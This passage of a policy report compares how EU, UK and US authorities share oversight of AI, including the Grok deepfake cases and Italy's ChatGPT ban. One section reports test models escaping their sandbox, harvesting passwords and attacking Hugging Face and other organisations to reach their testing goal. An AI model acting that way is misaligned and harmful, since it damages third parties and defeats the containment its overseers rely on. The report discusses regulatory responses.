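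Companies have a fair reason to want this protection, since they might otherwise hand over a document for one purpose and be penalised for another. But it weakens the main advantage of sharing oversight, because the energy regulator may have to gather the same evidence again. A financial supervisor that is also an AI Act authority could even hold a file in that role that it is not allowed to use when supervising banks. The rules are looser for information that national authorities find on their own. They should report anything relevant to a large bank's soundness to the European Central Bank, and each year they tell competition authorities about anything that might interest them.

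### Are the authorities ready?

Member countries had to set up their supervisory arrangements by August 2025. Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025) reported that some were creating new central authorities and others were giving the job to existing ones.

Ireland chose to distribute oversight among existing regulators, including the Central Bank of Ireland for finance, the Commission for Communications Regulation for telecoms and the Data Protection Commission, and planned a central office to coordinate them. If a bank and a telecoms operator had the same problem, each case would go to a regulator that knows the industry. The central office could connect the two cases if the regulators told it which AI model was behind each complaint. Ireland's arrangements also matter to other countries because the AI Office will send Ireland many of the incident reports about the American technology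 companies with a European base there.

*EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, March 2026) described governments struggling to coordinate their regulators, which differed in structure and capacity. Officials hoped that single points of contact and stronger EU-level coordination would help, but saw no quick solution.

The EU cited national delays and late technical standards among its reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. These were due to begin on 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

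Some credit tools may stay outside the duties for longer. If a company puts a tool on the market before December 2027, the duties apply only once the tool's design changes significantly. Providers often replace their models. If a new model does not count as a significant change of design, a bank could keep an old tool outside the rules for years, even as its underlying model changed completely.

Other parts of the Act already apply. The first bans on harmful practices took effect in February 2025, and a ban on sexual deepfake systems followed on 2 December 2026. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

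The AI Office's capacity is uncertain. Shortly before its enforcement powers began, it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It now must also supervise every system that a model's developer or its group provides, with some exceptions. The regulation calls for adequate resources but leaves the amount to the ordinary EU budget process.

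### Incidents during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) recounts that the models had a narrow testing goal and inferred that Hugging Face probably held the solutions. They collected passwords and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI learned of the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it. Anthropic then reported that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

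The AI Office is the only authority that can enforce the AI Act's rules for models, but those rules may not cover incidents in which a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers could not say how the exemption applies to such an escape.

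The companies have a good textual argument, because they were testing and OpenAI's models were unreleased. For this reason, Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Hugging Face's servers were certainly part of the real world, but a lawyer for OpenAI could reply that "real world" refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, whereas OpenAI had planned to keep its models contained.

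People whom Bloomberg interviewed said the Commission could also argue that the incidents reveal a failure to assess risks properly. This might avoid part of the problem, because a developer that already sells powerful models in the EU has continuing duties to assess and reduce their risks. The exemption also covers only what happens before release, so a test on a model already on sale would be harder to exempt.

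The Commission has moved in stages:

- On 1 September it said it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).
- In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had received such requests. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, as Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports. The Commission's questions to developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.
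- On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it was still assessing the companies' answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A breach could bring a fine of up to 3% of annual sales.

If the exemption does apply, no other authority can enforce the AI Act in the AI Office's place, because the Office's jurisdiction is exclusive. Other laws offer some backup. HSF Kramer notes that the duty to report a personal data breach is the same whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. But that duty falls mainly on the organisation that held the data, so a data protection authority may learn a great deal about Hugging Face's servers and very little about why OpenAI's models escaped.

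### Central oversight or sector control?

The EU gave the AI Office more power mainly for consistency, since 27 countries might interpret the same rules differently for the same chatbot. The AI Office already supervises the models, and a company that sells one product across Europe would deal with one authority. The DMA High Level Group's *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence*, from a group of EU digital regulators, gives some support to the concern about inconsistency. It found that EU digital laws lack consistent terms for AI, and warned that authorities could enforce too much or too little if they did not interpret the laws coherently. However, it recommended closer cooperation rather than a single enforcer.

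One argument for sector control is that sector supervisors already know their field. A financial supervisor already examines how a bank lends and, according to the preamble to the EU AI Act, can build AI checks into that work. The AI Office would have to learn about lending from scratch. The 2026 regulation partly reflects this argument, since it leaves several areas with specialised supervision to national authorities. But it does so unevenly, because a financial supervisor oversees the bank's own credit tool while the AI Office, whose expertise is in models rather than loans, oversees the developer's competing tool.

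Another argument against a single enforcer is that nobody else can step in if it makes a mistake. De Hert and Hajduk (2024) argue in *EU cross-regime enforcement, redundancy and interdependence* that overlap between EU digital regulators can strengthen protection if they cooperate. They build on a 2023 judgment in which the EU's highest court allowed Germany's competition authority to consider data protection law while investigating Meta, provided it worked closely with the data protection authorities. Their argument applies Landau's idea of redundancy to European law. The AI Office's exclusive power removes this backup only within the AI Act, because data protection, consumer and competition authorities keep their own powers.

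The developer's control over the model is probably the best reason for treating its own products differently. If the AI Office orders the developer to fix its credit tool, the developer may have to retrain the model, which could also fix its customers' products. A financial supervisor that finds the same fault in a bank's own tool can order only the bank to act. The supervisor can get information about the model through the AI Office within 30 days, but Article 75 does not oblige the AI Office to have the model fixed.

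## How do the UK and the US divide it without a general AI statute?

Neither the UK nor the US has an AI Act or an AI Office. Both rely mostly on existing regulators applying laws that predate general-purpose AI.

### Britain's five principles

The British policy comes from a white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government decided against a new regulator and asked the existing ones to apply five principles in their own fields:

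- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision.

The principles have no legal force, so a regulator can act on one only where its own legislation allows. Ofgem, for example, can't use the fairness principle to order a developer to retrain a model.

The white paper accepted that separate regulators might interpret the principles differently or leave gaps, so it planned a central government function to track risks across sectors and help regulators work consistently. The science ministry began to set this up, and the government announced £10 million for the regulators. WiredGov reports that in May 2024 a committee of MPs called that sum "clearly insufficient", even when compared with only the UK revenues of leading AI developers.

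The same MPs welcomed a government promise to check whether regulators needed new powers, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. Almost two years later, in February 2026, the MP Chi Onwurah was still raising this gap analysis with the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

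At least 13 British regulators now have some responsibility for AI, by Computer Weekly's count. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that no single body coordinates them. The central function seems never to have been able to make two regulators compare their cases, whatever it achieved inside government. The committee also thought developers were far too free to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to prevent harm.

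### The promised AI bill

The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models. More than a year later, it had not consulted on a bill. A witness quoted by UK Parliament in October 2025 said ministers had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected it to do little about systems such as ChatGPT.

A new prime minister took office in July 2026 and gave Narayan a place in cabinet. Since then the government has given mixed signals:

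- In September a spokesperson said nobody should assume that the existing rules would always be sufficient, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).
- In October Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to legislate "wherever necessary". A few days earlier Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, had described a government struggling to agree how far the rules should go.
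- Later that month the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give it very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.
- In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British AI law because it could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports. Reynolds also rejected mandatory outside testing before release, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

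Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government now wants an international agreement before any dedicated law at home, and hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure that agreement. Reynolds's worry is reasonable if Britain alone imposed expensive requirements, because a developer could release a model elsewhere first. It is less convincing for a duty to report serious incidents, which would cost a large developer very little.

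For now Britain depends on developers' goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, is not a regulator and can access unreleased models only if developers cooperate. The report lists ten gaps, including no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a deployment.

### What the British regulators can reach

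Narayan told the human rights committee that most British regulators check AI after a company has released it. The main exception he could think of was data protection law, which sets conditions firms must meet before they automate certain decisions. Officials from three regulators gave similar evidence in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). Neither the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, nor the Equality and Human Rights Commission can refuse approval to a new AI product. Ofcom's powers apply where someone uses AI in a sector it regulates.

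UK regulators' resources differ greatly. Ofcom has around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. The equality commission's budget has been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, described as a 35% cut over ten years.

Ofcom's witness could not immediately think of an AI harm that none of the three regulators covered, since data protection and equality law apply almost everywhere. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said in evidence published by the UK Parliament that several areas have no regulator, including recruitment, employment, and the administration of benefits and tax.

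A law may apply to an employer or a government department even though nobody inspects it the way the FCA inspects a bank. Stephenson's example is the tax authority's attempt to find people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the claimants had not permanently left. No specialist regulator was responsible for checking the system before it flagged those families.

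### Four regulators and one shopping assistant

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is the closest thing Britain has to a meeting place for AI regulators. The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom formed it in July 2020, and the FCA joined the following year. It is voluntary, has no powers over firms, and can't allocate cases to its members or settle disputes between them.

In its March 2026 paper on AI agents, the DRCF imagines a large retailer whose assistant recommends products, books deliveries, arranges refunds and applies personal discounts. All four members might take an interest in it:

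- If the assistant decides by itself whether to offer a customer credit, the ICO may ask whether a person was meaningfully involved.
- If it recommends store credit or insurance, the retailer may need the FCA's authorisation.
- If it looks through other shops' websites for a substitute product, it might count as a search engine under the Online Safety Act. The retailer would then have to assess the risk of showing people illegal content, under Ofcom's supervision.
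- If it makes refunds hard to get, or exchanges sensitive information with competitors, the CMA could act under consumer or competition law.

The four DRCF members agree that existing law applies to AI agents. This is useful because a retailer might otherwise blame its software for a bad decision. But the paper is explicitly not a statement of policy, and a retailer that reads it still has four sets of rules to work through. Most surprisingly, a shop could become subject to the Online Safety Act after a small change to how its assistant looks for products, though the DRCF says this would depend on the facts.

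### The joint advice pilot

The DRCF has also tested whether its members can give a company a single answer. For a year from April 2024, its AI and Digital Hub offered free, informal advice on products that concerned at least two of the four regulators. Computer Weekly reported that the government provided almost £2 million and that companies did not know where to take such complicated questions.

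| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications | 30 |
| Full responses | 9 |
| Partial assistance | 11 |
| Published case studies | 8 |
| Target time for a response | 8 weeks |
| Actual time | 93 to 169 days (about 13 to 24 weeks) |

These figures come from the DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025). One lead regulator drafted each response, but every regulator involved had to approve it, so each in effect had a veto. In the EU, by contrast, data protection authorities can outvote the lead authority. The DRCF attributes the delays partly to its members' different approval procedures, and partly to unfinished guidance and applicants who needed help working out what to ask. Its members also differed in how much risk they would accept, which made it hard to agree on wording. The DRCF admits that it was still aiming for fully cohesive answers.

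Some firms benefited. One applicant said that without the advice it would have launched in the UK without knowing what rules existed, and another company made the UK a priority market. But if the DRCF spent the whole grant, the cost was close to £100,000 for each of the 20 applicants it helped, although some of that would have covered setup and advertising. The advice was also non-binding, and the firms had asked for it. Four regulators would probably find it harder to agree on what to do about a developer that disputed their findings and had hired lawyers.

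In October 2025 the DRCF replaced the pilot with a programme organised around topics, beginning with AI agents. The DRCF (2026) reports that participating firms asked for consistent rules across regulators and worried about relying on a few model providers.

### Ofgem's absence

Like the equality commission, Ofgem is outside the DRCF. In May 2025 it published its own guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector*, on how energy companies should govern AI, manage its risks and train their staff. The guidance describes good practice and adds no new licence conditions.

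A supplier that followed this guidance carefully might catch the agent that sets up unaffordable repayment plans, but it would not learn that a bank had the same problem with the same model.

Adding Ofgem and the other AI regulators to the DRCF might not be the best solution. If up to four regulators needed as long as 24 weeks to approve informal advice, 13 could easily need longer. Ofgem needs warnings about faults in models far more than a vote on advice to retailers.

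### The Federal Trade Commission's reach

In the US, the FTC comes closest to a general AI regulator, because its ban on unfair or deceptive practices makes no exception for AI. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. In September 2024 the FTC announced five AI cases under its existing powers, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer".

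The FTC can generally act against an AI developer directly. However, the FTC Act exempts banks, savings institutions, federal credit unions, airlines and common-carrier services, and the FTC's power over insurers and nonprofits is limited. For a first breach of the Act's general ban, the FTC can usually order a company to change its behaviour but not fine it.

Sector agencies cover much of the rest with laws that also predate the technology. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected borrower to specific reasons for the rejection, even if the lender used an AI model it doesn't fully understand. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls covers AI-generated voices.

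The energy supplier in the running example would be the hardest to fit in, because household energy suppliers in the US answer mostly to state utility commissions. A federal agency that discovered the fault might have to warn dozens of state bodies, some with very few staff who understand AI.

### Nvidia to one agency, Microsoft and OpenAI to the other

The FTC and the Justice Department share enforcement of competition law. To avoid duplicate cases, each checks with the other before opening an inquiry, a process called clearance. In June 2024 The New York Times reported that they had divided the leading AI companies between them, with the Justice Department taking the lead on Nvidia, whose chips most large AI models run on, and the FTC on Microsoft and OpenAI.

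Both agencies then moved fairly slowly. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the Justice Department had sent Nvidia a subpoena, but Nvidia said it had not received one. In November, Bloomberg reported that the FTC had opened a broad investigation of Microsoft that included cloud computing and AI. In January 2025, FTC staff published a study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including Microsoft's with OpenAI. The staff described ways such deals might harm competition but did not decide whether any was illegal.

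When the agencies divide the work by company, each firm knows which agency will oversee it, but these companies are closely linked. In September 2025 Nvidia, which is assigned to the Justice Department, announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which is assigned to the FTC. The agencies would have to negotiate again over which of them examined the deal, and the US has no equivalent of the CMA to decide if they disagreed.

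### Washington's interventions in 2026

In June 2026 a presidential executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not require a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

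The Commerce Department therefore did what no British regulator could, using rules written mainly to control exports. The episode also weakens Reynolds's argument a little, because a decision in Washington can cut off Britain's access to an American model whether or not Britain passes an AI law.

The FTC separately confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. An investigation like this could reveal why a model mistakes questions for instructions.

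It is unclear whether anyone is responsible for passing such a discovery on. The Washington Examiner reported that the president announced an AI task force on 4 October, led by the director of national intelligence. Under that leadership, it will probably pay more attention to national security than to unwanted loan applications. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any bank or communications regulator sees the results.

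### Sector rules in twenty jurisdictions

Many other governments rely on sector law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys rules that deal specifically with general-purpose AI or its particular risks. It covers the EU and 19 countries with no developer of the most advanced models, including the UK, but not the US or China. As of 30 July 2026, the survey had found 101 documents (laws, guidance, strategies and proposals) containing 382 relevant provisions. About a quarter of the documents and about a quarter of the provisions were specific to one sector, and all of these came from ten of the twenty jurisdictions.

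| Sector | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Financial services | 21 |
| Digital services | 17 |
| Criminal law | 12 |
| Democracy and elections | 11 |
| Courts | 10 |
| Children's safety | 9 |
| Health | 8 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 |
| Market competition | 4 |
| Education | 0 |
| Environment | 0 |

The study counted no provisions for education because it excluded guidance on classroom use that did not concern serious incidents or risks to a whole sector. It also counted none for the environment, but Schwab and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since seven provisions in general AI documents mention environmental harm. Energy is not among the nine sectors with provisions either. This does not mean that energy suppliers are unregulated, because the study did not count ordinary licence rules or guidance on AI in general, but it suggests that few energy regulators have thought about one model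 serving many firms.

Financial regulators have used the sector approach most effectively. None of their 21 provisions is a statutory duty, yet 15 come from bodies that could enforce them. Schwab and colleagues think this works because the regulator already supervises the firm and can raise the subject at their next meeting. But that relationship doesn't include the model's developer, which limits what the rules can do. Only four of the 97 sector provisions involve evaluating a general-purpose model itself, and nobody can enforce those four.

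The UK is the study's clearest example of oversight spread across many documents. Only two of its 16 documents are binding, and both apply to particular sectors. These counts may change, because the study is a working paper and an AI model helped extract much of the data.

Its most important finding for the running example is that no incident-reporting duty in the study requires anyone to combine reports from different developers or compare them across models. Each duty requires an organisation to report on its own model, product or service, and no jurisdiction has created a body to combine or compare the reports. Existing resilience rules in finance do require firms to look for a common cause behind separate incidents, but a bank can only examine its own incidents.

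## What happened when several regulators faced the same chatbot?

Some chatbot faults are so public that many regulators hear of them in the same week, without anyone having to combine reports. This happened with OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023 and xAI's Grok in January 2026.

### Grok in January and February 2026

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which belongs to the same group as the social network X. It is available as a standalone service, and a version is built into X, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

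| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X |
| 7 January | The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says it has asked X and xAI for urgent information |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 9 January | X limits image requests to the Grok account to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X |
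| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation into xAI |
| 15 January | Ofcom notes X's statement that it has stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people |
| 16 January | California's attorney general sends xAI a letter demanding that it stop |
| 26 January | The Commission opens a formal case against X |
| 3 February | The ICO opens investigations into X and xAI; Ofcom explains why it cannot investigate illegal images made with standalone Grok |
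| 6 February | Creating or requesting an intimate image of someone without their consent becomes a crime in the UK |
| 16 February | The UK government promises to bring chatbots under the rules on illegal content |
| 17 February | Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opens an inquiry into X; Ofcom announces an audit of X and Grok |

Ofcom opened a formal case only a week after its first letter, and X announced its main restrictions three days later. It is hard to say who prompted those restrictions, because X was under pressure from several governments at once. Indonesia had already blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia on 11 January.

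Ofcom (2026) welcomed the restrictions but sensibly kept its case open. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that a Reuters investigation found Grok was still producing sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented.

### When does British online safety law cover a chatbot?

Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which Parliament wrote mainly for social networks, search engines and pornography sites. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) had set out how the Act applies to chatbots on 18 December, less than three weeks before Ofcom contacted X. A chatbot is outside the Act altogether if it meets all three of these conditions:

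- People can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users.
- It does not search more than one website or database when it answers.
- It cannot generate pornographic content.

A chatbot that fails one of the tests comes under the Act, but not everything it produces does. In its February statement, Ofcom (2026) explained that images a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally outside the rules. The exceptions are images that people can share with other users of the chatbot, and pornographic images, which the provider must keep away from children.

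The same illegal image can therefore fall inside or outside Ofcom's powers, depending on how someone made it and what they did with it.

| What the user does | What Ofcom can investigate |
|---|---|
| Asks the Grok account on X, which posts the image publicly | Whether X assessed the risk, protected users and removed such images quickly |
| Makes the image with standalone Grok and keeps it | If it is pornographic, whether the service checks users' ages; otherwise nothing |
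| Makes the image with standalone Grok and posts it on X | How X deals with the post, but not why Grok made the image |

As a result, if a man used standalone Grok to make a pornographic image of a colleague, Ofcom could ask whether xAI had checked that he was an adult, but not why Grok had generated the image.

X might dispute even the first row. A social network's safety duties concern content from its users, and the law firm Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* argues that posts from an account the provider controls are not user content. X could say that this describes the Grok account, and Ofcom could answer that a user asked for each picture. Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act* points out that the Act's definition of user content includes content that a user generates or shares using software. It is uncertain whether that extends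 to an account run by the provider.

### Good coordination and a missing power

Ofcom and the ICO seem to have coordinated well. They published their statements on the same day, each mentioned the other's work, and neither left the matter to the other. Ofcom investigated whether X had protected its users from illegal content. The ICO investigated whether X and xAI had used personal data lawfully and built adequate safeguards into Grok. The regulators already had contact through the DRCF. The main evidence that they coordinated well is their own statements, and they have not published what information they exchanged.

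The ICO's case also gave Britain a way to reach the developer. According to the ICO (2026), its investigation covers how xAI designed and developed Grok, and the regulator can order changes or impose a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ICO has had some success with AI developers in general, and said in October that ten of them had changed their data practices (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

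But the ICO's powers depend on personal data. A realistic sexual image of an invented child may involve no identifiable person, although possessing it is a crime in Britain. The police could prosecute whoever asked standalone Grok for the image. Ofcom could not investigate its creation, and the ICO would have to find some other misuse of personal data, perhaps in how xAI trained the model. Cooperation would not have given either regulator a general power to make xAI prevent such images.

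### Where the Grok cases stand

Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information in January. It also planned an audit for February and March in which its researchers would use test accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision when it last updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October.

In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and related complaints. It had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without an age check, which X corrected immediately. Ofcom said this flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had led to the investigation. It made no finding on X's duties to children and said it might return to them. An investigation with broad access to a company can evidently uncover unexpected problems and lead to fixes, but after nine months Ofcom had not resolved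 the original question.

Ofcom could not itself order X to switch off the image tool in the meantime. It can ask a court for an interim order against a service, but it needs nearly as much evidence as it would for a full order. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, explained this to a House of Lords committee in October (Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*). He suggested that the committee consider a new power for Ofcom to demand interim action in urgent cases.

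The ICO had reported no outcome by early December, and the European Commission's case was still pending. The Commission is using the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X had published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

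Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's own service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could avoid assessing a risky product by treating it as separate. This would be easier than changing regulators, since the company would only have to leave the product out of its report.

The Irish inquiry is likely to take the longest. The DPC, X's lead authority, had already opened an inquiry in April 2025 into whether X could use public posts to train Grok, so it is examining both Grok's training data and its outputs. If the second inquiry, into outputs, takes as long as the DPC's TikTok case, it will finish in September 2029.

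California had the most direct route to the developer. Its attorney general could write to xAI, a Californian company, without first showing that Grok was a social network or search engine. But the letter of 16 January was only a demand, and the state would need a court to enforce it.

### What legislators changed

The British government responded quickly to Ofcom's account of the gap, announcing on 16 February that it would make chatbot providers subject to the Act's duties on illegal content, as Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) reports. The power to do this became law on 29 April in the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

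Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* explains that the new section 216A lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit certain serious offences. The section covers any internet service capable of producing AI-generated content, so it could reach standalone Grok, but chatbots get no new duties until ministers make the regulations. Woodhouse's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a House of Commons Library overview from October, still described the Act as covering user-to-user and search services, which suggests that ministers had not yet made any.

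Writing the regulations may be difficult. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would complicate an Act that is already too prescriptive. A duty to remove illegal posts quickly makes sense on a social network but would achieve little in a private conversation, where the user has the image as soon as the chatbot produces it.

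The 2026 Act also makes it a crime to make or supply "nudification" tools, and creates offences covering AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. Platforms will have 48 hours to take down intimate images shared without consent. A general chatbot with poor safeguards may not count as optimised for abuse, so the power over ordinary chatbots matters. In March the House of Lords voted for a broader offence of developing or supplying a chatbot that produces certain content. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes an offence like this as part of the final Act, but RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) still called it a proposal in June.

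The EU instead banned certain AI systems outright, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. According to the preamble to the European Union regulation that introduced it, a provider may not supply a system in two situations:

- It intends the system to generate intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
- Such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them.

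The second situation is the relevant one for Grok, because it does not require xAI to have intended the images. A provider also has to respond when people find ways around its safeguards. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material, so a shop that uses a badly protected image generator for its catalogue does not break it.

The ban applies to the system however people reach it, which avoids the distinction that stopped Ofcom. Because xAI and X belong to the same group, the AI Office should be the sole enforcer of the ban against both versions of Grok. Under the preamble, assessment of an AI system inside a very large platform starts with the platform's own risk reports, but X's reports left Grok out. The AI Office can still investigate without them.

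Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or should have enforced the Digital Services Act more vigorously. The criticism is fair for images on X, because the Commission already had power over the platform and had not finished its case. But stronger enforcement would not have closed Britain's gap over standalone Grok, because the Online Safety Act did not cover the creation of most illegal images with it.

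Both reforms are also narrow. Legislators closed the gap that had caused a scandal but left the more general one open. Neither reform would help the bank customer in the running example, because an unwanted loan application is not an intimate image and is probably not illegal content.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. The authority objected to the training data and complained that ChatGPT gave false information about people and did not check users' ages. On 11 April it set conditions for restoring the service, which returned on 28 April.

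OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so Italy had no lead authority to wait for. Every other national authority had the same power over OpenAI on behalf of people in its own country, which was close to concurrent jurisdiction.

The European Data Protection Board set up a task force on 13 April so that the authorities could share information. The authorities agreed on a common set of questions for OpenAI, and in May 2024 the task force published preliminary views on matters such as collecting training data from websites. The task force could not make decisions or impose fines. No other European authority followed Italy in ordering a ban, perhaps because Italy's conditions had already improved the service for everyone, or because the others were content to leave the work to Italy and the task force.

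In December 2024 the Italian authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not told the authority about the March 2023 leak, and had not been open enough with users. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said the amount was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

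Italy's emergency order had more effect than its final decision. The order led to changes that users could see within a month, while the formal case took 20 months to reach a fine that a court later overturned. But the order was also blunt, because people in Italy lost the whole service for four weeks, including uses unrelated to the authority's concerns.

### Was the move to Ireland forum shopping?

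OpenAI announced a Dublin office in September 2023, less than six months after the Italian ban. On 15 February 2024, its Irish company became responsible for the data of ChatGPT's European users. From then on, Ireland's DPC led new cross-border cases, while Italy kept its case about OpenAI's earlier conduct.

The timing of OpenAI's European headquarters looks suspicious. The company had just learned that any national authority could shut down its service in that country without consulting the others, and a European headquarters removed most of that risk. Critics had also accused the DPC of leniency for years.

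The GDPR lets every company with a main establishment in the EU deal with one authority. A fast-growing company would probably have opened a European office anyway, and Dublin has an English-speaking workforce with many experienced technology staff. No public evidence shows that OpenAI chose Ireland because it expected a gentler regulator, and its move there did not protect it from the Italian fine.

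The rules contain a safeguard against moves that exist only on paper. Two days before OpenAI's change took effect, the European Data Protection Board issued an opinion that a company's European headquarters counts as its main establishment only if it decides why and how the company uses personal data and has the power to carry out those decisions. If managers in San Francisco decide everything, the company has no main establishment in the EU and any national authority can act.

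On the available evidence, this looks like the rule working as it ordinarily does. Whatever OpenAI's motives, it still affected supervision. In January 2025, within days of DeepSeek's chatbot becoming popular, the Italian authority ordered the Chinese developer, which had no European establishment, to stop processing Italians' data. To do the same to ChatGPT now, the authority would have to justify an urgent measure lasting up to three months, or persuade the DPC to act.

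### The two cases compared

| | Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a case 7 days later | Italy issued an order 10 days after the data leak |
| Who had power over the developer | The ICO and Ireland's DPC over personal data; California's attorney general; Ofcom only for age checks | Every EU data protection authority; Ireland's has led since February 2024 |
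| What regulators shared | Ofcom and the ICO coordinated their roles and announcements | A common questionnaire and preliminary legal views |
| What was out of reach | In Britain, xAI's safeguards against illegal images that involve no personal data | Faults that do not involve personal data |
| Outcome by December 2026 | X restricted Grok in January; no final decision from Ofcom, the ICO or the Commission | OpenAI changed the service within a month; the court annulled the fine |

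For the DPC, the table describes its general powers, since its Grok inquiries are into X and not xAI.

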